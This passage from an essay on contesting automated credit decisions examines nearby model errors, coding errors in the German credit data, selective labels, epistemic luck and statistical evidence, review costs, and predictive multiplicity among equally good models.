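Theorem 3 states when a conflict of this kind proves an error nearby. Suppose the anchor's precision is 95%, so the lender approves only 5% of the nearby applicants who meet the anchor's conditions. Suppose also that 10% of all nearby applicants meet those conditions and are covered by a correct reason rule in favour of approval. The lender approves too few applicants to include all of that 10%, so it must be wrongly refusing some of them. In general, to prove an error, the overlap between the anchor and the reason rule has to be larger than the share of exceptions the anchor allows.

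Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that even this doesn't show that the decision about the applicant is wrong, but the theorem assumes that the reason rule applies to her. By their definition, a correct reason rule that covers an applicant is sufficient for the decision it supports. If the rule supports approval and she was refused, her refusal is epistemically incorrect, and there is no need to look at her neighbours.

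Their Counterexample 3 has the same problem. It uses the invented lender's applicant at 0.55, whom the lender correctly approves. The anchor runs from 0.25 to 0.75, where the lender approves everyone, and the reason rule is to refuse everyone below 0.5. The two overlap close to the applicant, and the lender wrongly approves people there, for example at 0.49. But the applicant at 0.55 is outside the reason rule, so she doesn't meet the theorem's assumption. The example shows only that a rule covering some of her neighbours doesn't determine the right decision for her.

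A correct reason is enough to overturn a refusal if it covers the applicant. The anchor adds little to her case, although it can help her see which considerations her reason has to outweigh. The hard part is establishing that the reason is sufficient. A large salary, for example, may seem sufficient until the lender mentions her debts.

In the German example, even the reason is unclear. The software numbered the text labels in alphabetical order, which sorts symbols and digits without regard to the size of the savings. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has the text labels under the same feature names that Freiesleben and colleagues use. When those labels are sorted alphabetically, code 3 is savings of 1,000 marks or more and code 4 is "no known savings". On this reading, the rule would treat having no known savings as a reason for approval.

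However, the labels are probably wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns of severe coding errors in the older release of the data, and the corrected release shifts the savings categories. The table combines the alphabetical order with the corrected codes, which Raco applies to the same loans in *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*.

| Code after sorting | Savings in the older labels | Savings in the corrected labels |
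|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 500 | Under 100 |
| 1 | 500 to 1,000 | 100 to 500 |
| 2 | Under 100 | None |
| 3 | 1,000 or more | 500 to 1,000 |
| 4 | No known savings | Over 1,000 |

With the corrected labels, a code of at least 3 means savings of 500 marks or more, which is a sensible point in an applicant's favour. The rule seems to be right by accident. If a bank had refused someone using the older labels, she would have had to find the coding error before she could argue about her savings.

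### Lenders see repayment only for loans they granted

All these arguments depend on who would have repaid, and a lender learns that only about the people it lent to. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how it affects the German data, drawing on a 2019 report by the statistician Ulrike Grömping. The bank had judged everyone in the data creditworthy and given them a loan. The applicant "refused" 1,344 marks therefore got her money in the 1970s, and only a decision tree trained decades later turned her down. The loans are also how we know that 37 of the applicants the unlimited tree refused were good payers. A bank that had used that tree to make its decisions would never have found this out.

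The data leave out the people the bank did turn away, which can bias what a model learns about applicants like them. Suppose 100 applicants have identical features and a loan officer approves 60 of them, of whom 48 repay. The recorded repayment rate is 80%. If all 40 refused applicants would have repaid, the group's true probability of repaying is 88%, and if none would have, it is 48%. If the threshold is 75%, the bank can't tell from the records whether refusing someone from this group is correct.

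Credit analysts try to fill this gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest method assumes they would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same features. That is reasonable if the earlier decisions depended only on recorded features, but not if the officer refused people for reasons that were never recorded. A lender can get better evidence by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, though this will lead to some extra defaults.

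A fully automated lender has a different gap in its records, because it has no figures for any combination of features that it refuses. Its figures for the people it approves aren't distorted by an officer's unrecorded impressions, since it gives the same answer to everyone with the same features.

The German data also overstate how often borrowers default, because whoever compiled them deliberately included far more bad loans than the bank's ordinary business would have produced. If only one in twenty of the bank's borrowers defaulted, an applicant whose chance of repaying looks like 50% in the data would really have a chance of about 89%. A model that uses the 30% share of bad loans without correcting it will refuse many people it should approve.

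Selective labels weaken the argument from the two loan amounts less than one might expect. The applicant needs evidence that approving her for 1,382 marks is correct, and the lender has repayment records for the loans it approved. Hardly any borrower will match her on the other 19 features, but the monotonicity rule lets her compare herself with borrowers who look no safer than she does on any feature, such as those who had larger loans and smaller savings but were otherwise like her. If the rule holds for each of those features, her probability of repayment is at least as high as the group's average. If that average is clearly above the threshold, her refusal was wrong, even if the lender has never lent to anyone exactly like her.

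## A refusal that is right by luck: does it still deserve a review?

The one-feature lender was right to refuse Anna, the applicant at 0.20, so she cannot show that the refusal was wrong. But the lender's model is wrong about half of all applicants, so it was right about her by luck. She could argue that a lender owes her both a correct answer and good reason to think it correct, and that the model's output isn't good reason when the model is wrong about applicants so similar to her. Philosophers have long studied beliefs that are true only by luck, and legal scholars disagree about whether courts should worry about them.

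### The one real barn

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a man, Henry, who drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Had he looked at a façade, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman expects most of us to deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, even though his belief is true and his eyesight is excellent.

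On Goldman's account, knowing something means being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. A façade is always a possible alternative, but it becomes relevant when there are façades in the district. Goldman leaves open whether it would still be relevant if the only façades were in Sweden, and he is attracted to the view that no single set of alternatives is correct. Someone choosing the radius of an applicant's neighbourhood faces the same difficulty.

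In philosophers' terms, Henry's belief is neither safe nor sensitive. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the believer would probably not have held it had it been false. A façade could easily have stood where the barn stands, and Henry would still have believed it was a barn.

### A bad lender's safe refusal

To apply these conditions to Anna, we can treat her refusal as the lender's belief that refusing her is correct, and nearby points as ways things could easily have been. Within 0.1 of her, the lender refuses everyone up to 0.25 and approves everyone else. All of those refusals are correct, and its only mistakes are approvals, so its belief that it should refuse her could not easily have been false. The belief is also sensitive, because approval would be correct only if Anna's number were above 0.50, and just above 0.50 the lender would have approved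 her.

Anna's case differs from Henry's because Henry gives the same verdict on barns and façades. A refusal like his would be correct, but similar applicants would be wrongly refused. The one-feature lender doesn't wrongly refuse anyone similar to the applicants it correctly refuses, since its correct and incorrect refusals are at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose a second lender has the same applicants and threshold of 0.5, but a much better model. It refuses everyone up to 0.52 and approves everyone above, so its only mistakes are refusals between 0.50 and 0.52. Clara applies to this lender with a recorded number of 0.45. The lender correctly refuses her, but it would also have refused her, wrongly, at 0.51.

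| | Anna | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded feature | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Applicants her lender decides wrongly | 50% | 2% |
| Distance to the nearest wrong refusal | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Is her refusal safe? | Yes | No |
| Is her refusal sensitive? | Yes | No |

Clara therefore has the better complaint under safety and sensitivity, although her lender is far more accurate. Both conditions depend on where a lender's mistakes are, and an accurate lender's mistakes will tend to be near the threshold, close to applicants like Clara.

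A broader version of safety requires that the lender's method not easily lead to any false belief about whether to refuse Anna. Her refusal fails that version, because at 0.26 the lender would have approved her by mistake. But this is an odd thing for her to complain about, since the error she narrowly avoided was getting a loan that she would probably have failed to repay.

Another of Goldman's examples helps Anna more. Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her for Judy, but he can't tell her from her twin, Trudy. If the woman could well have been Trudy, Sam doesn't know that she is Judy. Similarly, Anna's lender can't tell her from Ben, the applicant at 0.80, because its model gives both of them an estimate of 0.40. If Ben had been in Anna's place, the lender would have refused him too, and that refusal would have been wrong.

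Ben is far outside Anna's neighbourhood, but he may still be a relevant alternative. Goldman suggests that people are more inclined to count an alternative as relevant if it is likely or similar to the actual situation. Ben is not similar to Anna, but applicants like him make up half of those the lender refuses. Anna's best argument from luck is therefore that the model can't distinguish her from people who should get a loan, which doesn't depend on the mistakes close to her.

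### Could Anna easily have been someone else?

The comparison with barns is also imperfect in another way. Safety concerns how things could easily have gone for one believer making one judgment, but a neighbourhood is a set of possible applicants, many of whom Anna could not easily have been.

The German applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 marks could easily have asked for 1,382, so the neighbour who did ask for that amount shows how her own application might have gone. An applicant who differs from her only in age may be just as close on the lender's distance measure. But she could not easily have been ten years older, so a mistake about an applicant of that age is little evidence of how easily the lender could have made a mistake about her.

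We would get a closer parallel if we kept Anna and her file the same and changed something about the lender, such as which past loans happened to be in its training data.

### Should the law care about luck?

Legal scholars discuss a similar problem as "statistical evidence". *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with a bus that causes harm. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will typically base a finding against the company on the witness's word but not on the market share, even though the chance of error is the same.

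Sensitivity explains the difference. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have said so, whereas the company would still have owned 70% of the buses. Enoch and colleagues also notice that people want to know why a witness was wrong, but don't look for an explanation when the market share points to the wrong company, because they knew this would happen about 30% of the time.

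A credit decision resembles the market share in being insensitive to the facts of the individual case. Of every 100 applicants at Anna's point, 20 would repay. If she is one of them, her recorded number is still 0.20 and the lender still refuses her. The same would be true if the lender knew every true probability. This insensitivity comes from deciding on a fixed set of recorded facts, and the lender's errors about her neighbours neither cause nor reveal it. Refusing one of those 20 is the kind of mistake we accept, but refusing Ben, at a point where 80 of every 100 applicants would repay, needs an explanation.

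Enoch and colleagues explain why statistical evidence seems suspicious, but they deny that the law should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. System A convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty, or when it meets some similar philosophical standard. System B doesn't meet that standard, but it convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism. The choice between Anna's lender and Clara's is similar. Anna's refusal meets the philosophical standards and Clara's does not, but any creditworthy person would rather apply to Clara's lender.

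Enoch and colleagues do find a practical reason to distrust statistical evidence, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. The law deters people only if their punishment depends on what they do. Suppose that 98% of the people at a stadium event got in without paying, and courts convict on that figure alone. John, who is deciding whether to buy a ticket, will expect to be convicted even if he buys one, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to pay.

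Lenders also create incentives, and this argument does count against the one-feature lender. If applicants can change their recorded number, someone at 0.74 who becomes a safer borrower and reaches 0.80 loses her chance of a loan. That is a good reason to fix the model, but it doesn't help Anna, who should not get a loan under the fixed model either. Enoch and colleagues also say that statistical evidence may not be suspect in some decisions about allocating resources. Lending is arguably one of these decisions, since a lender predicts repayment, while a court decides what someone did.

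Other philosophers think that how easily an error could happen matters in itself. *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice* (Pritchard, 2018) imagines two hidden bombs, each with a 1 in 14 million chance of going off. The first explodes if certain numbers come up in the national lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, a very weak football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence of Polish in a speech. Pritchard considers the first bomb much riskier, because only a few lottery balls would have to fall differently for it to explode. He concludes that wrongful convictions can be rare and still pose too great a risk if they could easily happen, and that they can be fairly common without being an easy possibility.

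The two lenders fit this description. Half of the one-feature lender's refusals are wrong, but Anna could not easily have been wrongly refused. Clara could easily have been, even though only 4% of the second lender's refusals are wrong.

Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, can't see why anyone facing a wrongful conviction would prefer Pritchard's measure of risk to the ordinary one. He sees a trial as mainly a search for the facts, and thinks statistical evidence alone can be enough for a conviction. One of his cases is a prison yard where 24 of 25 identically dressed prisoners killed a guard and nobody can tell which one did not. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, also doubt the value of safety in law. They are answering Michael Pardo, who had argued that safety is the property that matters there.

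Krauss's objection is even stronger for credit. Pritchard's bombs are equally likely to explode, so ease can break the tie. But the lenders differ in accuracy by a factor of 25, and a standard that favoured Anna's refusal over Clara's would ignore that difference.

### Anna and Ben need the same review

Even if luck doesn't make Anna's refusal objectionable, she may still deserve a review because she and Ben would get the same letter from the lender. A rule that relies on the letter must give a review to both of them or to neither. Ben should certainly get one, so Anna should too, even though hers will confirm the refusal.

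This argument fits Huang and Grote's triggering standard. It is also compatible with Freiesleben and colleagues' view that nearby errors can't justify a reversal, since the reviewer would reverse only Ben's refusal. Neither paper settles how many reviews are worth holding. The table below assumes 1,000 applicants to each lender, a review for every refused applicant who has an error within 0.1, and reviewers who always find the correct decision. In it, a repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 10.

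| | One-feature lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 500 | 520 |
| Wrongly refused | 250 | 20 |
| Reviews held | 350 | 120 |
| Reviews that reverse the refusal | 71% | 17% |
| Lender's average gain per review | 5.4 | 0.03 |

The one-feature lender would profit from these reviews even if each review cost half of what the lender earns on a repaid loan. For the second lender, almost any cost is too high. The applicants it wrongly refuses are barely above the threshold, so it would make very little by lending to them, though each of them may want the loan as much as Ben wants his.

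These figures also assume that somebody can identify the errors. If an approved point nearby were enough to trigger a review, the one-feature lender would hold 200 reviews and reverse 100 refusals. It would not review the 150 wrongly refused applicants from 0.85 up, the safest of all, because it approves nobody close to them. A lender that made no mistakes would still have to hold 100 reviews, one for each refused applicant just below the threshold, and would reverse no refusals.

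Freiesleben and colleagues answer a related worry about cost by suggesting that a lender unable to support applicants who contest its decisions perhaps shouldn't automate those decisions at all. They are defending access to other kinds of evidence, which can show that a decision was wrong. Their reply is much less convincing as a defence of reviews that even a perfect lender would have to hold. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

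### A hearing whatever the result

Some arguments for a review don't depend on evidence of error. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, base the right to contest partly on fair procedure and dignity, whatever the result. On such a view, Anna should be able to put her case to someone because the decision matters to her, even if the refusal was correct.

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, gives an example from American criminal courts. Judges in several states can consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some defendants have not been allowed to question it as they could a human witness. Whether this violates due process is still in dispute. The defendants' complaint doesn't depend on the score being wrong, although questioning the program might show that the score is wrong. Walmsley also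 argues that a person can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.

This is a stronger argument for reviewing Anna's refusal than any based on her neighbours, and it doesn't depend on them. An applicant at 0.10, with no error within 0.1 of her, has the same claim to a review. The one-feature lender would therefore have to offer 500 reviews instead of 350. If everyone accepted, the extra 150 reviews would reverse no refusals on the recorded facts. Walmsley also warns that human review can be slow and that reviewers may be biased. A biased reviewer could replace a correct refusal with a mistaken approval.

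A hearing, unlike a check of the model, can still let Anna say what the lender didn't record. Cen and Raghavan argue for a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Huang and Grote's example of Yaojun shows what an exception might look like. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and wouldn't have done so if he weren't vegan. Linking vegan diets to fatigue is sensible in general, since they tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with thalassemia tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him.

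Anna is not an exception judged by her recorded number, because refusal is correct at 0.20. She may still be one of the 20 in 100 applicants at her point who would repay, but any refused applicant might be an exception in this way, and the lender's mistakes at 0.26 don't make it more likely that she is. She needs a fact about herself, as Yaojun has. If she has one, she can use it even against a lender whose model is perfect.

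Huang and Grote put the burden of finding an error on the person who contests the decision. A right to be an exception would presumably shift some of that burden to the lender, which would have to check for signs that its rule doesn't fit an applicant before it refused her. The one-feature lender could find all 250 of its wrong refusals without hearing from anyone, by comparing them with its riskier borrowers at 0.74, most of whom repaid. The same search would find none of the second lender's 20 wrong refusals, because that lender has never approved anyone riskier than the people it refuses.

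## An applicant on whom equally good models disagree

Besides looking for errors the lender's model makes on similar applicants, one can check how other models treat the same applicant. If a lender retrained its model with the same care, the new model would differ slightly and might approve someone the first one refused. When models that perform equally well overall disagree about one person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

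The two tests can give different results. Clara's lender approves everyone whose recorded number is above 0.52, although the correct cut-off is 0.50. Suppose its training process could just as easily have produced any cut-off between 0.48 and 0.52. Each of these models decides at most 2% of applicants wrongly. The lender wrongly refuses applicants at 0.51, which is close to Clara's 0.45, but every possible model would refuse Clara. Dora's number is 0.51. Three quarters of the possible models have a cut-off below 0.51 and would approve her, so the lender refused her only because of the model it happened to get.

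Disagreement between equally good models about an applicant is better evidence than a nearby error. If some models approve Dora and others refuse her, some of them must be wrong about her, but every model could be right about Clara despite the mistake at 0.51.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) combines the two tests in a measure called local discrepancy. It compares one model's prediction for a person with other models' predictions for points near her. Clara could get a positive score even if all the models agree about her, so the measure is less useful for contesting her own decision.

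### Where equally good models come from

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, divides the choices a developer makes while building a model into three kinds. Some are intentional, such as picking a simple model because people can understand it. Others are conventional, such as keeping popular settings without checking that they suit the task. The rest are arbitrary, such as the choice of random seed, the number that starts the random number generator used in training. A different seed can produce a different model, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

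Models that do about equally well on test data form a Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name to the field in 2001. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Bruce Hoadley of the credit scoring company Fair Isaac replied to him that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics had performed the same on the test sample.

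Most researchers count a model as equally good if its performance is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require that it come from the same selection process, applied to the same data. A model selected this way also fits what the developer already knows about lending, whereas a model that merely performs well may not.

George, Needell and Ustun (2025) point out in *Observational Multiplicity* that the data could have been different too. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying may have defaulted through bad luck. If other borrowers had been unlucky instead, the same process would have produced a different model. A lender can't make the same loans again, but it can simulate doing so. It fits a model, uses the model's probabilities to draw new outcomes for the same borrowers, fits another model to those outcomes, and repeats. Each person's estimate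 will vary from one model to the next. George and colleagues expect it to vary most for people whose true probability is near one half and for people with few others like them in the data, so an applicant with an unusual file is especially exposed to this kind of luck.

### At least this many models are wrong about her

Theorem 4 of Freiesleben and colleagues turns such disagreement into a number. Suppose the applicant's file is accurate, and the lender's model is a random draw from those its process could have produced. Let *a* be the share of these models that approve her. The probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her is then at least

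min{*a*, 1 − *a*}

If a share *a* of the models approve the applicant, the remaining 1 − *a* refuse her. If the correct decision, given her features, is to refuse her, the models that approve her are wrong, and their share is *a*. If the correct decision is to approve her, the models that refuse her are wrong, and their share is 1 − *a*. In both cases, the share of wrong models is at least the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*.

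Suppose a lender could have ended up with any of 100 models, and 30 of them approve the applicant. Either those 30 are wrong or the other 70 are, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about her.

| Models that approve her, of 100 | Wrong models if she should be refused | Wrong models if she should be approved | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.10 |
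| 30 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.10 |

A lender can train only a sample of the possible models, and estimates from a sample tend to be too low. Suppose exactly half of all possible models approve the applicant, so that the bound is 0.50. If a lender trains only two models, half the time they will agree and it will report 0. Otherwise it will report 0.50, so its average estimate will be 0.25. With 100 models the average rises to about 0.46.

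### Why 0.30 is not the chance that her refusal is wrong

The theorem applies to a lender that hasn't yet picked its model. Once the model has refused an applicant, the theorem doesn't give the probability that she should have been approved. Suppose each of 1,000 applicants would be approved by 30 of the 100 models, but only 50 of the applicants should be approved. A randomly drawn model makes the wrong decision for 32% of the 1,000 applicants on average, which is consistent with the bound. But if the lender's model refuses all 1,000, only 5% of the refusals are wrong.

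Dora's lender also refused Eva, who is at 0.49. Eva's refusal is correct and Dora's is wrong, but the bound is 0.25 for both, because a quarter of the lender's possible models would approve Eva and a quarter would refuse Dora.

The bound can never exceed one half, so it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It measures how evenly the models are split, whichever side has the majority, so it falls as approvals rise above half. If 90 of 100 models approve an applicant, she seems to have a strong case, but the bound is only 0.10, the same as if 10 approved her. She would do better to cite the 90 approvals than the bound.

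Freiesleben and colleagues list predictive multiplicity among the evidence that can be enough to reverse a decision. Theorem 4 doesn't support that on its own, because a lender that relied on the bound would have to reverse Eva's refusal along with Dora's. The bound is a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that it also loses its force if the lender has good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others.

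### When a majority of models is evidence for her

Most of the possible models are right about both Dora and Eva, because the models' cut-offs are spread evenly around the correct one. Most models are also right under a more general assumption, that half of them overestimate an applicant's probability of repayment and half underestimate it. If more than half approve her, at least one model that underestimates her probability puts it above the threshold. Her true probability is higher than that estimate, so approval is correct.

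A large majority of models in her favor strengthens her case even if this assumption is only roughly true. To defend refusing her when 90 of 100 models approve her, a lender has to maintain that all 90 overestimate her. If only 30 approve her, it is much easier to believe that all 30 overestimate her.

But the majority can be wrong about an applicant even when every model performs well overall. If the possible cut-offs had ranged from 0.50 to 0.54, three quarters of the models would have wrongly rejected Dora, although none would have decided more than 4% of applicants wrongly.

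An applicant who finds one model that is as accurate as the lender's and would approve her has no reason, from accuracy alone, to trust it over the lender's. The two models are right or wrong together when they agree, and exactly one is right when they disagree. Their overall accuracy can therefore be equal only if each is right about exactly half of the people on whom they disagree.

With a larger set of models, such as 100, the lender can check whether majorities are reliable by finding past borrowers whom 90 of the models would approve and seeing how many repaid. But it may have lent to few people of the kind its current model refuses.

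### How many people get conflicting predictions

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures that researchers still use. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the chosen model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change after switching to a single competing model. The paper applied both to records of defendants scored by COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending. According to *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), the paper found that a competing model only 1% less accurate could change over 17% of predictions, and that 44% of predictions depended on the choice of model. On data about violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians.

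*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extended these measures to estimated probabilities. According to *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024), estimates varied by more than 10% for 82% to 100% of people on three datasets. A lender's decisions would vary much less. For example, a lender with a threshold of 0.80 would refuse an applicant whether the estimate was 0.40 or 0.55.

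Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025), in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, tested how much a developer's choice of settings changes a model's predictions. They trained six kinds of model on 21 datasets and recorded the largest share of predictions that changed when they moved away from the default settings. The average was 61.5% for extreme gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and 4.4% for *k*-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases. These figures overstate how much equally good models disagree, because the comparison included settings that gave worse models. But they also found models with the same performance whose predictions differed considerably.

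A later experiment by Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, also used COMPAS data. They trained 500 small decision trees and found that about 48% of people received conflicting predictions. They then used an algorithm that finds every sufficiently good tree of this kind. It found over two million, but the share rose only to 52%.

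These percentages count a person even if only one model out of two million disagrees about her, and the bound in Theorem 4 would be practically zero for such a person. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also calculate each person's conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority, which Theorem 4 also uses. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise finds that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that conflict may be far milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

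The two trees trained on the German loans give a rough figure for how often credit models disagree. One refused 70 of the 200 test applicants and the other refused 26, so they disagreed about at least 44 people, or 22%. But their accuracies were 68% and 73%, which many researchers would not call equal.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, explains that models' error rates limit how often they can disagree. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about at most 20%, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.

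### What a lender could do about it

At a minimum, a lender could tell the applicant that equally good models disagree about her. Freiesleben and colleagues propose this, and say the GDPR arguably covers such information already. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that developers meet the accuracy rules of the EU's AI Act by giving the companies that use their models a tool for calculating each person's conflict ratio. A bank that bought its model could then see which decisions are unreliable, but the applicant might not.

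A lender could also average the models' estimates and apply its threshold to the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and 70 models estimate 0.78 for an applicant while 30 estimate 0.95. The average is 0.83, so the lender would approve her even though most of the models' estimates are below the threshold. This is a good reason to give applicants the estimates as well as the number of approvals. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses a related approach, which finds groups of people on whom models disagree and moves the models' predictions for those groups closer together.

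Averaging has drawbacks for applicants, though. Meyer and colleagues warn that it can hide the disagreement and so make a model harder to challenge. Disagreement between lenders can also help applicants, because someone refused by one bank may succeed at another. If every bank bought the same averaged model, anyone it refused would be refused by all of them.

Another proposal is for the model to abstain from deciding when the alternatives conflict. If the lender abstained whenever any competing model disagreed, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguity figure, which was 44% for COMPAS. Meyer and colleagues add that abstaining on a loan application amounts to refusing it unless somebody else then decides.

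A member of staff could resolve the disagreement, and the public seems to like this idea. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 American adults about eight uses of AI, such as tax audits and detecting tumours, though none concerned credit. Learning that an equally good model disagreed did not lower people's overall rating of a system's fairness, but they did care how the disagreement was resolved. When offered two ways of resolving it, they chose a human expert 79.5% of the time that option appeared and a random choice 27.9% of the time, although some philosophers consider randomising the fairest solution. They also disliked using the original model. The researchers didn't tell participants that the disagreement was about them, and doing so might have changed their answers.

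*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how reviewers respond to arbitrary scores. The researchers built two similarly accurate models for a selective American university and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Yet showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the scores as cut-offs. A loan officer who sees only a score and a short file may rely more on the score.

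Review is most valuable when the models' estimates of the applicant's chance of repaying are far apart, because the lender has then learned little about people like her and further facts could make a large difference. It is nearly pointless when all the estimates lie close to the threshold. If they are 0.79 and 0.81, for example, a lender that earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 40 on a default can expect to gain or lose only 0.5 by approving her.

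All of this costs money. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that a lender would have to train several models and make sure each meets strict standards of fairness and accountability. Ganesh and colleagues note that this can be expensive for large models. Frohnapfel and colleagues think a few stored models would often be enough. The cost of human review depends more on how much disagreement the lender tolerates before calling in a reviewer.

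### Who chooses the models

An applicant could nearly always find some model that would approve her. George and colleagues observe that it is often trivial to build a model that performs almost identically to another but gives one person a different result. A lender could just as easily collect models that would all reject her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the lender to draw the models at random from the plausible ones, and to construct the set without regard to her features.

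It also matters how much less accurate than the best model a model can be and still count as equally good. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues allow a difference of up to ten percentage points. By that standard the two German trees are equally good, but so is approving everyone, which was correct for about 70% of the test applicants, so every refused applicant would have an equally good rule in her favour. Frohnapfel and colleagues avoid this by using data in which such a rule would be correct only about half the time.

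Defining the set of equally good models by the lender's own selection process also avoids this problem, since no serious lender's process would produce a rule that approves everyone. But this gives the lender control over the result. If its process fixes the seed and every other setting, it can produce only one model from the same data, so the set contains no other model that could disagree.

Even a large set of models can miss conflicts if the models are too similar. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half of the points were impossible to classify reliably. When they trained 10,000 trees on the same sample, they found far too little conflict. They came much closer to the true amount with only 200 trees, each trained on its own random draw from that sample. A lender that trains all its models on the same data, as Freiesleben and colleagues' definition allows,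 may therefore report too little disagreement.

### When all the models are wrong together

Varying the sample doesn't help if the data are misleading. If a bank has mislabelled its savings categories, as happened in the German data, every model it trains will learn from the wrong labels. If it has lent only to a certain kind of person, every model may be wrong about everyone else in the same way. All 100 models from his lender's process could refuse Ben, at 0.80, and the bound would then be 0 even though his refusal is wrong.

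An error in the applicant's own file has the same effect. Theorem 4 assumes that her recorded features are correct. If the bank has entered her income as €2,000 instead of €3,000, all 100 models will use the wrong figure, and all may well result in a refusal. To contest that refusal, she needs to see what the bank has recorded about her.

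## An applicant whose file is wrong or leaves something out

So far, the points near an applicant have mattered only because the lender might be wrong about other applicants there. But her own file may contain an error, and the correct information might put her at one of those points.

Suppose a lender always decides correctly on the features it receives. As in the one-feature example, each applicant's true probability of repayment equals her true number, and the lender approves everyone whose number on file is above 0.5. Frida's file says 0.48, so the lender refuses her. But the number on file could be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, so her true number is between 0.43 and 0.53. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 30% chance that the lender should have approved her.

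Frida can't point to a mistake about any of her neighbours, because this lender makes none. A counterfactual explanation can still help her, even if it reveals no fault in the model. If she learns that the lender would have approved her at 0.51, she knows that an error of 0.03 in her file would have been enough to lose her the loan. An applicant recorded at 0.40 with the same 0.05 margin of error could be at 0.45 at most, so no correction would get him a loan.

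The 30% justifies checking Frida's file, but not yet approving her. Her average probability of repayment over the whole range is 0.48, so a lender that could learn nothing more would be right to refuse her. But a lender can usually find out whether her true probability is above 0.50, for instance by asking for her payslips, whereas evidence about the model rarely settles a case this clearly.

### Proving the true value

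Theorem 5 of Freiesleben and colleagues gives conditions under which a wrong entry makes a decision epistemically contestable. It assumes that the model makes the correct decision for every combination of features. If an applicant can prove that her true features differ from the recorded ones, and the model decides differently on the true ones, then the decision she received was wrong, because it was the opposite of the correct decision for her true features.

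The theorem assumes that the model is right about everyone. No real model is, but Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender that denied the assumption would have to question the model it relies on. The theorem therefore shows what a lender must accept if it stands by its model. It doesn't guarantee that the corrected decision is right. For example, the flawed one-feature lender refuses an applicant whose file lists 0.20 and would approve her if she proved that her number is 0.30, although refusal is correct at both values. But that lender could hardly object, since it approves everyone else at 0.30. The argument also works under a weaker assumption, that the model is right at the applicant's true point.

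She can use this argument only if she discovers the error. In Huang and Grote's example, an automated system rejects Aisha's mortgage application because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, outdated data or an incorrect formula. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate her own and see that it is already lower. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that she needed a larger deposit, and she would learn nothing about the error. Because such errors tend to be random, no method of choosing counterfactuals will reliably expose them.

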